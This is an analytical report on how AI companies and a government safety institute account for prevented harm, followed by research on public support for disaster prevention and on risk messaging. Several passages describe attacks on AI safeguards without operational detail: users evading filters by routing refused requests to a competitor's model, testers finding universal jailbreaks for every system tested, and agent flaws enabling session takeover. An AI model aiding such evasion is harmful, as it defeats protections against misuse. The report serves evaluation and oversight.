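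AI companies could score some of their own near misses. Suppose a criminal gets past a model's filter and obtains working attack code, but the company's staff notice and close the account before the criminal uses it. The company could send similar requests, disguised, through its systems and measure how often staff miss them. It could also test how often the code would have worked against typical victims. But it would still have to guess how likely the criminal was to go ahead, and that likelihood would change because criminals, unlike diesel generators, learn from failed attempts and look for ways around safety systems. A precursor score for AI misuse would therefore be most reliable for the parts that involve only machines.

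### What AI companies publish

AI companies' threat reports describe cases and count accounts. They don't include scores, and they usually don't estimate the harm prevented. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says it chose the most notable and novel ones. In the part about weapons, it defines "disrupted" as having banned every account it could link to the people involved, so the term describes an output.

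Counts of banned accounts are an especially poor guide to results. Anthropic based a separate study of hackers on 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. In the September report, it describes a single campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba to copy Claude's abilities using a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. Banning that pool removed about six times as many accounts as the hacking study covered, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

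Anthropic is fairly open about the limits of its bans. It banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, but acknowledged that the ban had no effect on the finished system, which runs on local computers. It also banned a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

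The case that received the most attention came in May 2026, when one of Anthropic's filters stopped a user from getting Claude's help with a grant proposal for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The research would have made the virus more harmful. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also help someone make a weapon. A prevention claim has four premises: a real hazard, harm if left alone, an action that removed the hazard, and nothing else that would have stopped the harm. In this case, some of them are much better supported than others.

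There is some evidence of a hazard. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It later saw research materials suggesting that the project had gone beyond a proposal. A laboratory accident is also possible in such work, even if everyone involved means well.

The evidence that harm would have followed is much weaker. Anthropic wrote that it is not claiming the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. A grant application is also a very early step. Before the virus could cause harm, someone would have to approve the money, the experiments would have to work, and someone would have to release the virus, by accident or on purpose. Virologists can write grant applications without AI, so the refusal may have added only a few days' work.

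Anthropic's own account gives reason to doubt that its action removed the hazard. The request had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developers had built a way to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. After the investigation, Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that the platform relied on, but the operator was back within days. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the results.

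Finally, outsiders have almost no way to judge whether something else would have stopped the harm. A funding agency might have rejected the proposal, or a safety committee might have demanded changes. Anthropic withheld the names of the country and the institution because identifying the scientists could put them in danger. That decision is reasonable, but it also prevents journalists from checking with the committee.

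So the published evidence gives moderate support to the first premise, little to the second, and none to the fourth, and it contradicts the third. Anthropic blocked the exchanges, learned how the platform worked, and warned other AI companies and governments. Those results are useful, but they fall far short of preventing a biological attack. Anthropic did not claim to have prevented one, and it wrote that its cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

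Headline writers were less careful, much as politicians had been with the 54 cases. The full headline of *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) includes a qualification, referring to misuse that "could have supported" biological weapons. The technology site Tom's Hardware left out this qualification in *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*, which does not indicate that the research had continued.

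Another of the biology cases supports a more modest claim of prevention, that filters reduced the help Claude gave. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so all the exchanges took place on its weakest models, which Anthropic estimated gave the researcher mostly clerical help. Independent experts could test the claim by giving the weak and strong models the same tasks, with the filters switched off, and comparing the answers. They would still need to know whether the researcher was getting better help from another company.

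The biosecurity specialist David Stiefel found the report encouraging, but John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was more concerned about who makes the decisions. Thickstun told Ortutay that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI were in an uncomfortable position because they were making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. In the chikungunya case, for example, Anthropic had to decide whether a government's virologists were doing legitimate science. The report's timing also gave readers a reason for caution, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and one of its researchers had resigned two days earlier, accusing the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

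OpenAI has published similar reports since February 2024. In October 2025 it said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, which is again a measure of output. It also acknowledged that the people it caught were mostly using AI to speed up old methods, and that its models had not given them new ways to attack. This suggests that many of them could have carried on without ChatGPT, only more slowly.

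OpenAI has sometimes estimated the effect of influence operations using the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo devised before joining the company. The scale runs from one, for posts that stay within a single community on one platform, to six, for operations that provoke violence or a change in government policy. None of the five operations that OpenAI described in May 2024 scored above two. The score is closer to a measure of outcomes than a count of bans is, and outsiders can check it by looking for the posts. But a low score could mean either that OpenAI stopped the operation before it found an audience or that the operation would never have found one. Comparing operations that OpenAI caught early with those it caught late would help to distinguish these explanations. If the late ones had much larger audiences, early detection probably mattered.

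The review of the 54 cases suggests how to check these reports properly. The oversight board had access to secret files, examined each case, and asked what would have happened without the program. A similar group could read Anthropic's and OpenAI's case files and publish a judgment on each case without naming the scientists or repeating dangerous details. It should also see a random sample of the cases the companies chose not to publish, since the published ones were chosen for being unusual.

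### How the UK institute accounts for itself

The British government's AI Security Institute tests models and doesn't run services that people can misuse, so it has less to say about particular criminals. It describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks" from advanced AI, and it makes its case on its home page by citing its research, partnerships and staff. The featured work includes a study in the journal *Science* of how AI models persuade people, and an expanded research agreement with Google DeepMind. The institute doesn't claim on the page to have prevented any harm, which is more honest than inventing a number of averted disasters but leaves taxpayers to work out what they are getting for their money. The government committed £100 million to the institute's predecessor in 2023.

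The most concrete evidence of the institute's usefulness comes from the companies whose models it tests. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI said it had changed its filters and enforcement in response to some of them. It also credited the institute's American counterpart, CAISI, with finding two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer. An attacker who combined the flaws with another trick could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

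These reports are better evidence than a list of tests because somebody fixed something as a result. A company has some reason to flatter a government body it works with, but it also has a reason not to advertise flaws in its own products. The reports don't show whether the company's own testers, or a friendly outsider, would have found the same flaws before a criminal did. Companies could supply some of this information with little effort by recording, each time the institute reported a flaw, whether their staff already knew about it. The smaller the share they already knew about, the more the institute would be adding and the stronger the case for its budget.

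The institute also publishes a measure of the kind Wilson recommended for the police, one that is narrow and can be compared over time. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes how long the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting a model to answer almost any forbidden question of a certain kind. For biological misuse, they needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. They still broke the safeguards of every system they tested.

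A rise from ten minutes to seven hours is a real improvement in protection, and another team could repeat the test, but the test doesn't measure how much misuse was prevented. If most people who want to misuse a model give up within an hour, the change would stop most of them, but it would do little to stop a determined group with a week to spare. The test also doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the institute, since the companies were strengthening their safeguards for their own reasons too. Comparing companies that received the institute's reports with companies that did not could help, although those that cooperate with a government tester probably care more about safety to begin with.

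No official evaluation or audit of the institute's effect on harm appears to be public. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, and asked the government to name them. It was sensible to ask about access, which a new body needs to do its work, but access is an even less direct measure of prevented harm than a count of tests. Britain's National Audit Office, which examines whether public spending gives value for money, could check which of the flaws reported by the institute the companies repaired, and ask what they would have done without the reports.

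## Whether the public undervalues prevention

The AI Security Institute and similar bodies depend on politicians for their budgets, and politicians depend on voters. Many political scientists have concluded that voters reward rescue and ignore prevention, so a leader who hands out checks after a flood gains more than one who raised the levee beforehand. If so, preventive institutions will struggle for money even when their evidence is good. The conclusion seems partly true. American voters have rewarded presidents for disaster relief and not for preparedness, but most Americans say they prefer prevention when researchers ask.

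### What voters have rewarded

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in almost every American county. They separated relief spending after a disaster, such as compensation for lost crops, from preparedness spending, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They then checked whether the president's party did better in a county when either kind of spending had risen there in the three years before the election. They adjusted for each county's usual politics, national swings and disaster damage.

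Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of a county's vote. Nationally, the party gained about one extra vote for every $27,000 in relief. The same increase in preparedness spending produced no measurable gain. The estimate is slightly negative, and its margin of error allows for a gain of at most about 0.1 points.

Federal spending changed as these incentives would suggest. Relief spending rose from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 before the 2004 election. Spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person, apparently because the government had turned its attention to terrorism.

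Healy and Malhotra also estimated what a dollar of preparedness is worth:

1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million.
2. Disaster damage in the next cycle was then about 0.105% lower, which saved $49.4 million out of $47 billion.
3. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in one cycle (49.4 / 6.7).
4. Levees wear out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. With 6% depreciation and 4% interest a year, each cycle's saving is worth about a third less than the one before. Adding up all the future cycles gives about $15.

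The $15 figure is rough, since the statistical error in the second step alone implies a range of about $3 to $27. It is also an average, so the next dollar will save less if the government does the most urgent projects first. But even $3 back for each dollar would be a good return, so neglecting preparedness is expensive.

Healy and Malhotra separated relief paid to individuals from relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris. Only the payments to individuals gained votes, so "rescue" is too broad a word for what these voters rewarded. Less than 1% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the results may reflect the appeal of receiving money more than a preference for cure over prevention. Healy and Malhotra wrote that voters "seem interested only in the cure," but election returns show only how people voted given what they knew, not what they would have preferred if they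 had known more.

### What Americans say they want

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024; final version in the *Journal of Politics*, April 2026) reports surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% said the government should give prevention priority over relief, and 20% said the reverse. Strong majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

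People sometimes make up an opinion because a survey asks for one. To check for this, Gilens and colleagues asked respondents what came to mind about disaster spending before the survey had mentioned prevention. About 30% brought up prevention and 33% brought up relief. They also tested whether counterarguments changed people's minds. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only arguments for it, and 0.72 among people who had also read arguments for relief. The equivalent figures for putting relief first were 0.61 and 0.55. By 2023, when Covid-19 was less on people's minds, support for spending more on prevention had fallen 6.6 points, but respondents still strongly preferred it to relief.

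The 2021 survey also described a governor running for re-election. Each respondent rated four versions of the governor, who had increased spending on prevention, on relief, on both, or on neither. Respondents read that the increases had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programs. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

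This is the opposite of what happened in the counties. However, the survey described a hypothetical governor and hypothetical taxes of no stated amount. Gilens and colleagues therefore looked for real votes, and found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Legislatures had put 11 of these on general-election ballots, and voters passed nine, or 82%, compared with 75% of all measures that reached the ballot this way. With so few cases, one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%. Supporters had also timed some of the votes to follow a disaster. Still, the results suggest that the public does care about prevention. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. The measure won 67% in Los Angeles County, although most of the money was for other parts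 of the state.

### How both findings can be true

Voters may like prevention but rarely hear about it. Everyone who took the survey learned what the governor had spent, but few residents of the counties can have known about preparedness spending there, which was about a dollar per person over three years. Journalists cover a flood and the aid that follows much more than a new drainage canal.

Suppose prevention wins over 33 of every 1,000 voters who hear about it, and relief wins over only 10. If 5% of voters hear about the prevention and 60% hear about the relief, prevention gains fewer than two votes per 1,000 voters and relief gains six, so a politician would get fewer votes for doing what voters preferred.

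A federal program called Project Impact offers some support for this explanation. In the late 1990s it gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and it involved local businesses and community leaders, so residents were more likely to notice it. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who held the White House, improved their vote share by 1.9% more in these counties than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000. But the government chose the communities, which may have differed from others in ways that also affected the vote.

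Self-interest could also explain both findings. Some voters in the counties had received relief payments, while people answering the survey had nothing to gain from either policy. Researchers could test the two explanations by telling randomly chosen households about a real preparedness project shortly before an election. If those households then supported the incumbent more than their neighbors did, lack of information would be at least part of the reason voters do not reward prevention.

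Politicians also seem to underestimate how much voters care about disaster preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of the study, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief. A legislator who thinks so has little reason to fund prevention or publicize it. Voters then don't hear about it or reward it, and the legislator concludes that they don't care about it.

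Short, who co-wrote the 2021 survey, has told officials who assume that voters won't reward prevention "you are wrong," according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*. That is too confident, because the survey shows only that voters might reward prevention if they knew about it, and officials can't count on voters knowing.

### Judging a particular plan

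People who favor prevention in general may still reject a particular plan. In *Prevention or relief?* (2026), an experiment from Stony Brook University, Americans read about a fictional town threatened by floods and rated a plan for either prevention or relief. Some read that the residents cooperated with the government, others that they did not. Participants did not support relief more than prevention, and they preferred prevention when the residents were uncooperative. Residents' lack of cooperation made participants less willing to pay for relief but did not affect their support for prevention.

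*Prevention or Relief?*, a poster by Kim, appears to be an earlier report of the same experiment, with 397 participants recruited online. The plan cost $80 million, or about $100 per taxpayer. People who rated the prevention plan read that the river "will rise" that year and do at least $100 million of damage. So they had no reason to doubt the danger, whereas real officials nearly always have to ask for money before anyone can be sure a flood is coming.

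People may also doubt that prevention will work. In an experiment in rural Malawi, described in Hartmann's *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?*, people chose between pairs of hypothetical candidates and rewarded relief more than preparedness. Hartmann's explanation is that voters value effective preparedness as much as effective relief, but are more pessimistic about whether preparedness will work. This could matter a great deal for AI, where even experts can't say how much harm most safeguards prevent.

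People also assume that expensive problems have expensive solutions. Andrews and Ryan tested this in *Preferences for Prevention* (2023), using an experiment that gave participants real incentives to decide well. Participants believed that preventing a disaster cost more when the disaster would do more damage, even after the researchers had told them otherwise. As a result, they failed to prevent small disasters and overpaid to prevent large ones that had cheap solutions. Stressing the damage could also backfire, because people came to see the disaster as too big to solve. Someone who hears that AI might kill millions may similarly assume that no affordable measure could help, even if a particular risk has a cheap remedy.

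Only some of this evidence comes from decisions with consequences. The county results and the ballot measures record real votes, and Andrews and Ryan used real incentives. The governor, the flooded town and the Malawian candidates were hypothetical, as was the $100 million that Bechtel and Mannino asked people to divide between preparedness and relief in *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (2021). These studies are fairly good evidence that Americans don't object to prevention, but weaker evidence of how much they would give up for it, because people can support a hypothetical tax without having to pay it.

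### Victims with names

People deciding whether to adopt a preventive measure also have to weigh identifiable people it may injure against "statistical victims" it would save, whose number can be estimated but whose identities are unknown. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the difference with a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation. Strangers will send her money, but few people will be upset if hospitals deteriorate for lack of tax revenue and slightly more people die.

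Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, apply this kind of reasoning to Cruise, a company owned by General Motors that ran self-driving taxis in San Francisco. In September 2023 a study reported that Cruise's cars had far fewer accidents than human drivers doing similar work, and 94% fewer accidents in which the taxi was at fault. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and pushed her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over, critically injuring her. California withdrew Cruise's permission to operate, and General Motors took the taxis off the road everywhere and stopped investing in them about a year later.

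Lehner and Yeo call the dragging a "counterfactual miss," a bad result that would not have happened if a human had made the decision. The public could see the injured pedestrian but could not identify anyone who had avoided injury because a Cruise taxi braked where a human driver would not have. They note that the overall safety figures seemed to play little part in the decision to withdraw the taxis.

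The Cruise case is less clear than they suggest. The safety figures came from Cruise's own blog. California's Department of Motor Vehicles also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, and Cruise later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report about the crash. A regulator could reasonably suspend a company for that even if its cars were safer than human drivers.

But Lehner and Yeo's main argument doesn't depend on Cruise. They also imagine a hospital that uses AI to help doctors find cancer in scans. In their invented figures, 200 of every 1,000 patients have cancer. Doctors find 145 of these cases without the AI and 160 with it. The table shows where the difference comes from and how many cases the hospital would trace to the AI.

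| Effect of using the AI | Cases per 1,000 patients | Chance that anyone notices | Cases noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a cancer the doctor would have missed | 25 | 1% | 0.25 |
| Leads the doctor to miss a cancer | 10 | 80% | 8 |

Hospitals investigate missed cancers but have little reason to investigate correct diagnoses. The AI finds 15 more cancers than it misses, but the hospital sees eight harms and almost no benefits. Lehner and Yeo score the hospital's interests, including the cost of lawsuits. Better diagnoses raise the score from 0.18 to 0.40, but blame for the mistakes traced to the AI lowers it to 0.15. The hospital is therefore better off without a system that would help its patients. This result assumes that a missed cancer traced to the AI hurts the hospital six times as much as a cancer found thanks to the AI helps it.

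AI safeguards have the same problem. A vaccine researcher whose request a filter blocks can put their name to a complaint, but someone the filter saved from poisoning will never know. Businesses that lost a day's work to rushed security patches in November 2026 could calculate their losses, while those the patches protected had no losses to count.

The imbalance can also favor safeguards. After an attack, the victims of a missing safeguard can be identified too, and people ask who failed to protect them. Healy and Malhotra suggest that the United States may have spent too much on airline security after September 11. Institutions therefore probably do too much to prevent a repeat of the last disaster and too little about dangers that have never caused one.

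One remedy is to make the harms a measure prevents as easy to discover as the harms it causes. Lehner and Yeo give the example of a new computer program that advises parole boards. If it replaces an old one, journalists can find serious crimes committed by prisoners whom the new program recommended releasing but the old one would have recommended keeping in prison. They can't find the crimes the new program prevented, because the prisoners who would have committed them are still in prison. If parole boards use both programs side by side, some prisoners will be released against the new program's advice, and any serious crimes they commit will count in its favor. An AI company testing a new filter could similarly run it in the background, without letting it block anything, and record which later cases of misuse it would have stopped.

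### When people dispute the danger

People disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, while almost everyone accepts that rivers flood and epidemics happen. Support for flood prevention is therefore an imperfect guide to support for AI safeguards. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of Americans believe AI does more harm than good, 9% believe the reverse, and 52% think the two are about equal. Even someone who worries about losing a job to AI may have no interest in paying to prevent an AI-assisted pandemic.

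Party loyalty could make the difference larger. Mendelberg, quoted in *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention*, contrasts disaster prevention, on which the parties mostly agree, with climate policy, on which skeptics distrust scientists who call for action. AI could resemble either case. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, found Democrats and Republicans only two to six points apart on the main safety questions. But *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a clear gap between the parties on regulation, although more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it.

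So far, AI safeguards are popular. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The wording probably helped, since voters were told the standards would address dangers such as bioweapons and AI escaping human control. But other pollsters got similar results. In July, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported that 89% of adults wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

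Some polls mention a drawback of caution. In April 2026, Swartz's firm asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping America's lead over China, and a majority chose stricter rules even if that meant losing the lead. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. These answers are more informative than support for a safeguard that seems to have no drawback. But falling behind China is a distant loss that the whole country would share, and many voters may not believe it would affect them.

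Safeguards may also make people more willing to accept AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% of voters would ban a local data center if the alternative was one built without AI-specific rules. When the alternative came with required safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38%. A company that wants to build a data center might therefore gain more from accepting rules than from fighting them.

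None of these polls appears to have asked people what they would personally pay. A better survey would present randomly chosen groups with the same safeguard at different prices, such as $1, $5 or $20 a month on a chatbot subscription, or with different error rates, such as a filter that wrongly refuses one harmless request in 1,000, in 100 or in 20. It could also vary the stated likelihood of the danger, since people who would pay $5 to prevent a disaster that is sure to happen may refuse to pay $5 to prevent one that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. A company could then offer some customers a real choice between a cheaper service and a more carefully tested one, and see whether they choose what they said they would.

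## Which messages and practices win support and trust

Most Americans favor prevention when a survey describes it to them, but an agency that has just stopped an attack has to explain to the public what it prevented. Researchers have tested several ways of explaining prevention, mostly with floods, fires, storms and vaccines. They measured different outcomes, such as how people divide a budget, whether they click on a link and how much they trust a number. A message can succeed on one outcome and fail on another. None of the experiments tested a claim to have prevented an AI harm, so applying their results to AI takes some guesswork.

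### Saying what prevention saves

Bechtel and Mannino asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief, and varied what they read beforehand. Everyone read that natural disasters had caused more than $1 trillion in damage since the 1980s. A randomly chosen third also read that, according to experts, more investment in preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. Another third read about forms of relief, such as medical assistance, and the rest read nothing more.

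People who read nothing more gave preparedness an average of $44.4 million. The Katrina passage raised this by $5.25 million, give or take $1.8 million, to just under half the budget. The passage about relief made no measurable difference. Republicans and Democrats responded about equally to the Katrina figures, and people who cared less about the environment responded more strongly.

Personal experience of a disaster seemed to influence people less than reading the passage did. Those who had lived through one divided the money much as others did, whether the researchers measured experience by people's own accounts or by local records of damage and injuries. An agency therefore can't assume that the public will be willing to pay for prevention after a bad flood or cyberattack.

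The shift of $5.25 million is modest for such a strong claim. People read that preparation could have saved $93 billion in one storm, and they still gave half the money to relief. They may have felt that victims need help whatever the government did beforehand. The passage also left out the cost of the preparations, so readers could not tell how good an investment they were. People divided the money right after reading the passage, with no one disputing it, so the effect might be smaller in a real budget debate.

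Participants saw no evidence for the Katrina figure beyond the word of unnamed experts, so an agency that exaggerated its savings might have won the same $5.25 million. The experiment shows that claiming savings can raise support, but it doesn't show that a well-supported claim works better than an unsupported one.

A second experiment with the same people suggests that they respond only weakly to the size of the net benefit. They considered a dam that would reduce the damage from a river flood by $20 million. Its price was randomly set at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million, so in a single flood it would return $10 for each dollar spent at the lowest price and $1.43 at the highest. On a scale from 10 to 100, average support was 62.9 at the highest price and only 4.8 points higher at the lowest. The difference in support between the $14 million and $8 million prices was small enough that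 it could be due to chance.

*Public support for more stringent vaccine policies increases with vaccine effectiveness* describes a survey experiment in seven countries in early 2022. People were more willing to support strict policies on a hypothetical booster when it was more effective, but support did not increase significantly further once effectiveness passed 70%. If AI safeguards are similar, which nobody seems to have tested, a company gains little support by announcing that its filter stops 99% of attacks when the evidence supports 75%. The exaggerated claim also leaves the company with more to explain when an attack gets through.

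Weller and Jamieson (2023), in *Correcting Myopia*, ran two online experiments on public health and Covid-19 with more than 3,400 respondents. Information about how well preparedness works increased support for it, even among people who had believed that public health programs were ineffective. This is encouraging because preventive institutions most need to reach the people who doubt them. The result also fits the idea that voters reward relief partly because they hear more about it than about preparedness, which the researchers had set out to examine, according to their project description, *Pandemic Preparedness* (Weller and Jamieson, 2022). But the experiments measured attitudes in a survey. An agency would first have to get people's attention, and people would then have to remember the information when they voted.

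### Making the danger local

*Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* (Nobel and Hiscox, 2025) reports a field experiment aimed at getting people's attention. In December 2023, just before the Australian summer, a large bank emailed 12,985 customers who owned homes in wildfire-prone areas of New South Wales. The email recommended clearing leaves from gutters, keeping the lawn short and removing anything that could feed a fire. A random half of the customers got a subject line and header that named their suburb, while the other half got general ones.

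| | General heading | Heading with suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 6,524 | 6,461 |
| Opened the email | 53.2% | 54.9% |
| Clicked for more information | 31 (0.48%) | 62 (0.96%) |
| Recorded visits to the web page | 4 (0.06%) | 19 (0.29%) |

Naming the suburb doubled the share of customers who clicked, adding about one click for every 200 emails. The difference in open rates could be due to chance, and some mail servers record an email as opened when nobody has read it. Nobel and Hiscox had planned to use visits as a main outcome but switched to clicks because the bank's system missed many visits. Changing the outcome after seeing the data can produce a flattering result, but here both visits and clicks were higher when the email named the suburb.

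The experiment tested the effect of naming the suburb in the email's subject line, which is narrower than testing whether people care more about local dangers. Both versions named the suburb in the body and said that the customer's property might be in a fire-prone area. The suburb's name may just have made the email stand out in the inbox. Personalization alone probably doesn't explain the result, because both subject lines began with the customer's first name. The researchers also don't know whether anyone who clicked went on to clear their gutters.

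Still, adding a place name takes almost no effort, and it seems safer than trying to scare people. *Wildfire imagery reduces risk information-seeking among homeowners as property wildfire risk increases* reports a field experiment in which postcards with frightening pictures made the homeowners in most danger less likely to seek information about their risk. Many wildfire professionals had believed that such pictures helped. They may have failed because people at high risk doubted that they could afford to protect their homes or that their efforts would work. The postcard advertised a website with advice on reducing the risk, but that may not have been enough.

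Many AI dangers have no physical location, but a warning can often name who or what is affected. For example, a warning to hospitals about a software flaw could put the hospital's name and the affected program in the subject line. An administrator can't act on a warning as general as "AI threatens critical infrastructure."

### "It almost happened"

When a flood stops at a family's doorstep, the family may conclude that their house stands high enough, or that another inch of water would have ruined it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risks, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for household evacuations, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water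 oil drilling.

Expertise doesn't seem to stop people from taking fewer precautions after a near miss. Newswise describes two earlier studies by the same researchers, in which members of the public and professionals in risk analysis and natural disasters decided how much flood insurance to buy and whether to leave before a hurricane. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss bought less insurance, or none, and were less willing to leave. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, thinks a near miss changes how bad people expect the outcome to be more than how likely they think it is. If so, telling people the probability of another hurricane may not correct the mistake. *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness* (Dillon, Tinsley and Burns, 2014) also found that what people did next depended on how they interpreted the near miss.

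Much of this research used hypothetical situations, and the evidence from real near misses is mixed. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024), interviewers telephoned 871 residents of flood-prone parts of Florida during the five days in 2019 when the hurricane threatened them. The storm never made landfall in Florida. Months later, 255 of them answered a second survey, and they worried less about flooding than before. But people naturally worry less once a storm has gone, and the study had no comparison group to show how much of the drop came from the near miss. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* found that residents thought the risk was lower after the fire but were more likely to plan each of nine precautions. Because these residents were both reassured and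 moved to act, an AIHA article for workplace safety professionals goes too far in calling the evidence that near misses reassure people "unequivocal."

The sense of a narrow escape also fades. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* combines a field study with two laboratory experiments. As time passed, people thought a failed terrorist attack had come less close to succeeding, which partly explained why they became less afraid of similar attacks. A new attempt revived their fear of terrorism in general. An agency that wants people to act on a near miss should therefore explain soon afterward how close the event came to causing harm.

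These findings present a tradeoff for an institution that wants credit for preventing harm. Saying that its defenses worked exactly as planned makes it look competent, but also encourages people to see the event as a disaster that did not occur. If the institution needs those people to install a patch, the statement may make them less likely to do so.

A claim that harm "almost happened" also has to be true. In the May 2026 case, telling the public that a mass attack had almost happened would have been misleading if the criminals' own errors would have made their program fail anyway. An agency can justify the word "almost" with the kind of near-miss score that nuclear regulators use, or at least by listing what else would have had to go wrong for the harm to occur.

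### Giving a range

Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people. One ran on the BBC News website, and the topics included immigration and global warming. Some people read a number alone, some read it with a numerical range, and some read a statement in words that the true number might be higher or lower. People who learned about the uncertainty saw the number as less certain, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. An agency that writes "between 3,000 and 5,000" therefore seems to risk losing less trust than one that writes "about 4,000, though this is uncertain."

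One of the five experiments repeated an earlier one with a national sample. Later studies have extended the finding to whole messages. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), Kerr, Schneider and colleagues gave British participants either a persuasive message or a balanced one that included risks and uncertainties. People trusted the two messages about equally when the topic was Covid-19 vaccines, but trusted the balanced one more when it was nuclear power. On both topics, the balanced message did best among people who started out neutral or opposed.

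However, people who read the persuasive message about nuclear power supported nuclear power more strongly, even though they trusted the message less. So an agency that wants money this year may do better with a one-sided message, but it has to weigh that gain against the risk that people will trust its next message less.

The case for candor is stronger when new evidence may contradict the message. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested this with 328 British adults in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. Participants read a government announcement, worded with either certainty or uncertainty, about how well a Covid-19 vaccine worked, and then read conflicting information. Those who had read the certain version lost more trust in the government, by about a third of a standard deviation, and their intention to get vaccinated fell more. The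 effect on trust was fairly small, and so was the sample. The finding is still relevant because claims about prevented AI harms are especially likely to meet conflicting evidence, such as a security firm's own count of the flaws a project has fixed.

The ranges in this research were also much narrower than many honest ranges for prevented harms would be. A reader who accepts "between 3,000 and 5,000" may conclude that nobody knows when the range is "between 1.1 million and 14.4 million," as it is across the two estimates for Covid-19 vaccines. Explaining which assumption makes the range so wide would probably help, but these experiments don't show whether it does.

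### When a warning turns out wrong

Institutions that warn of danger worry that false alarms will make people ignore later warnings. Tornado warnings are useful for studying this because forecasters issue many of them and can check afterward whether a tornado occurred. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

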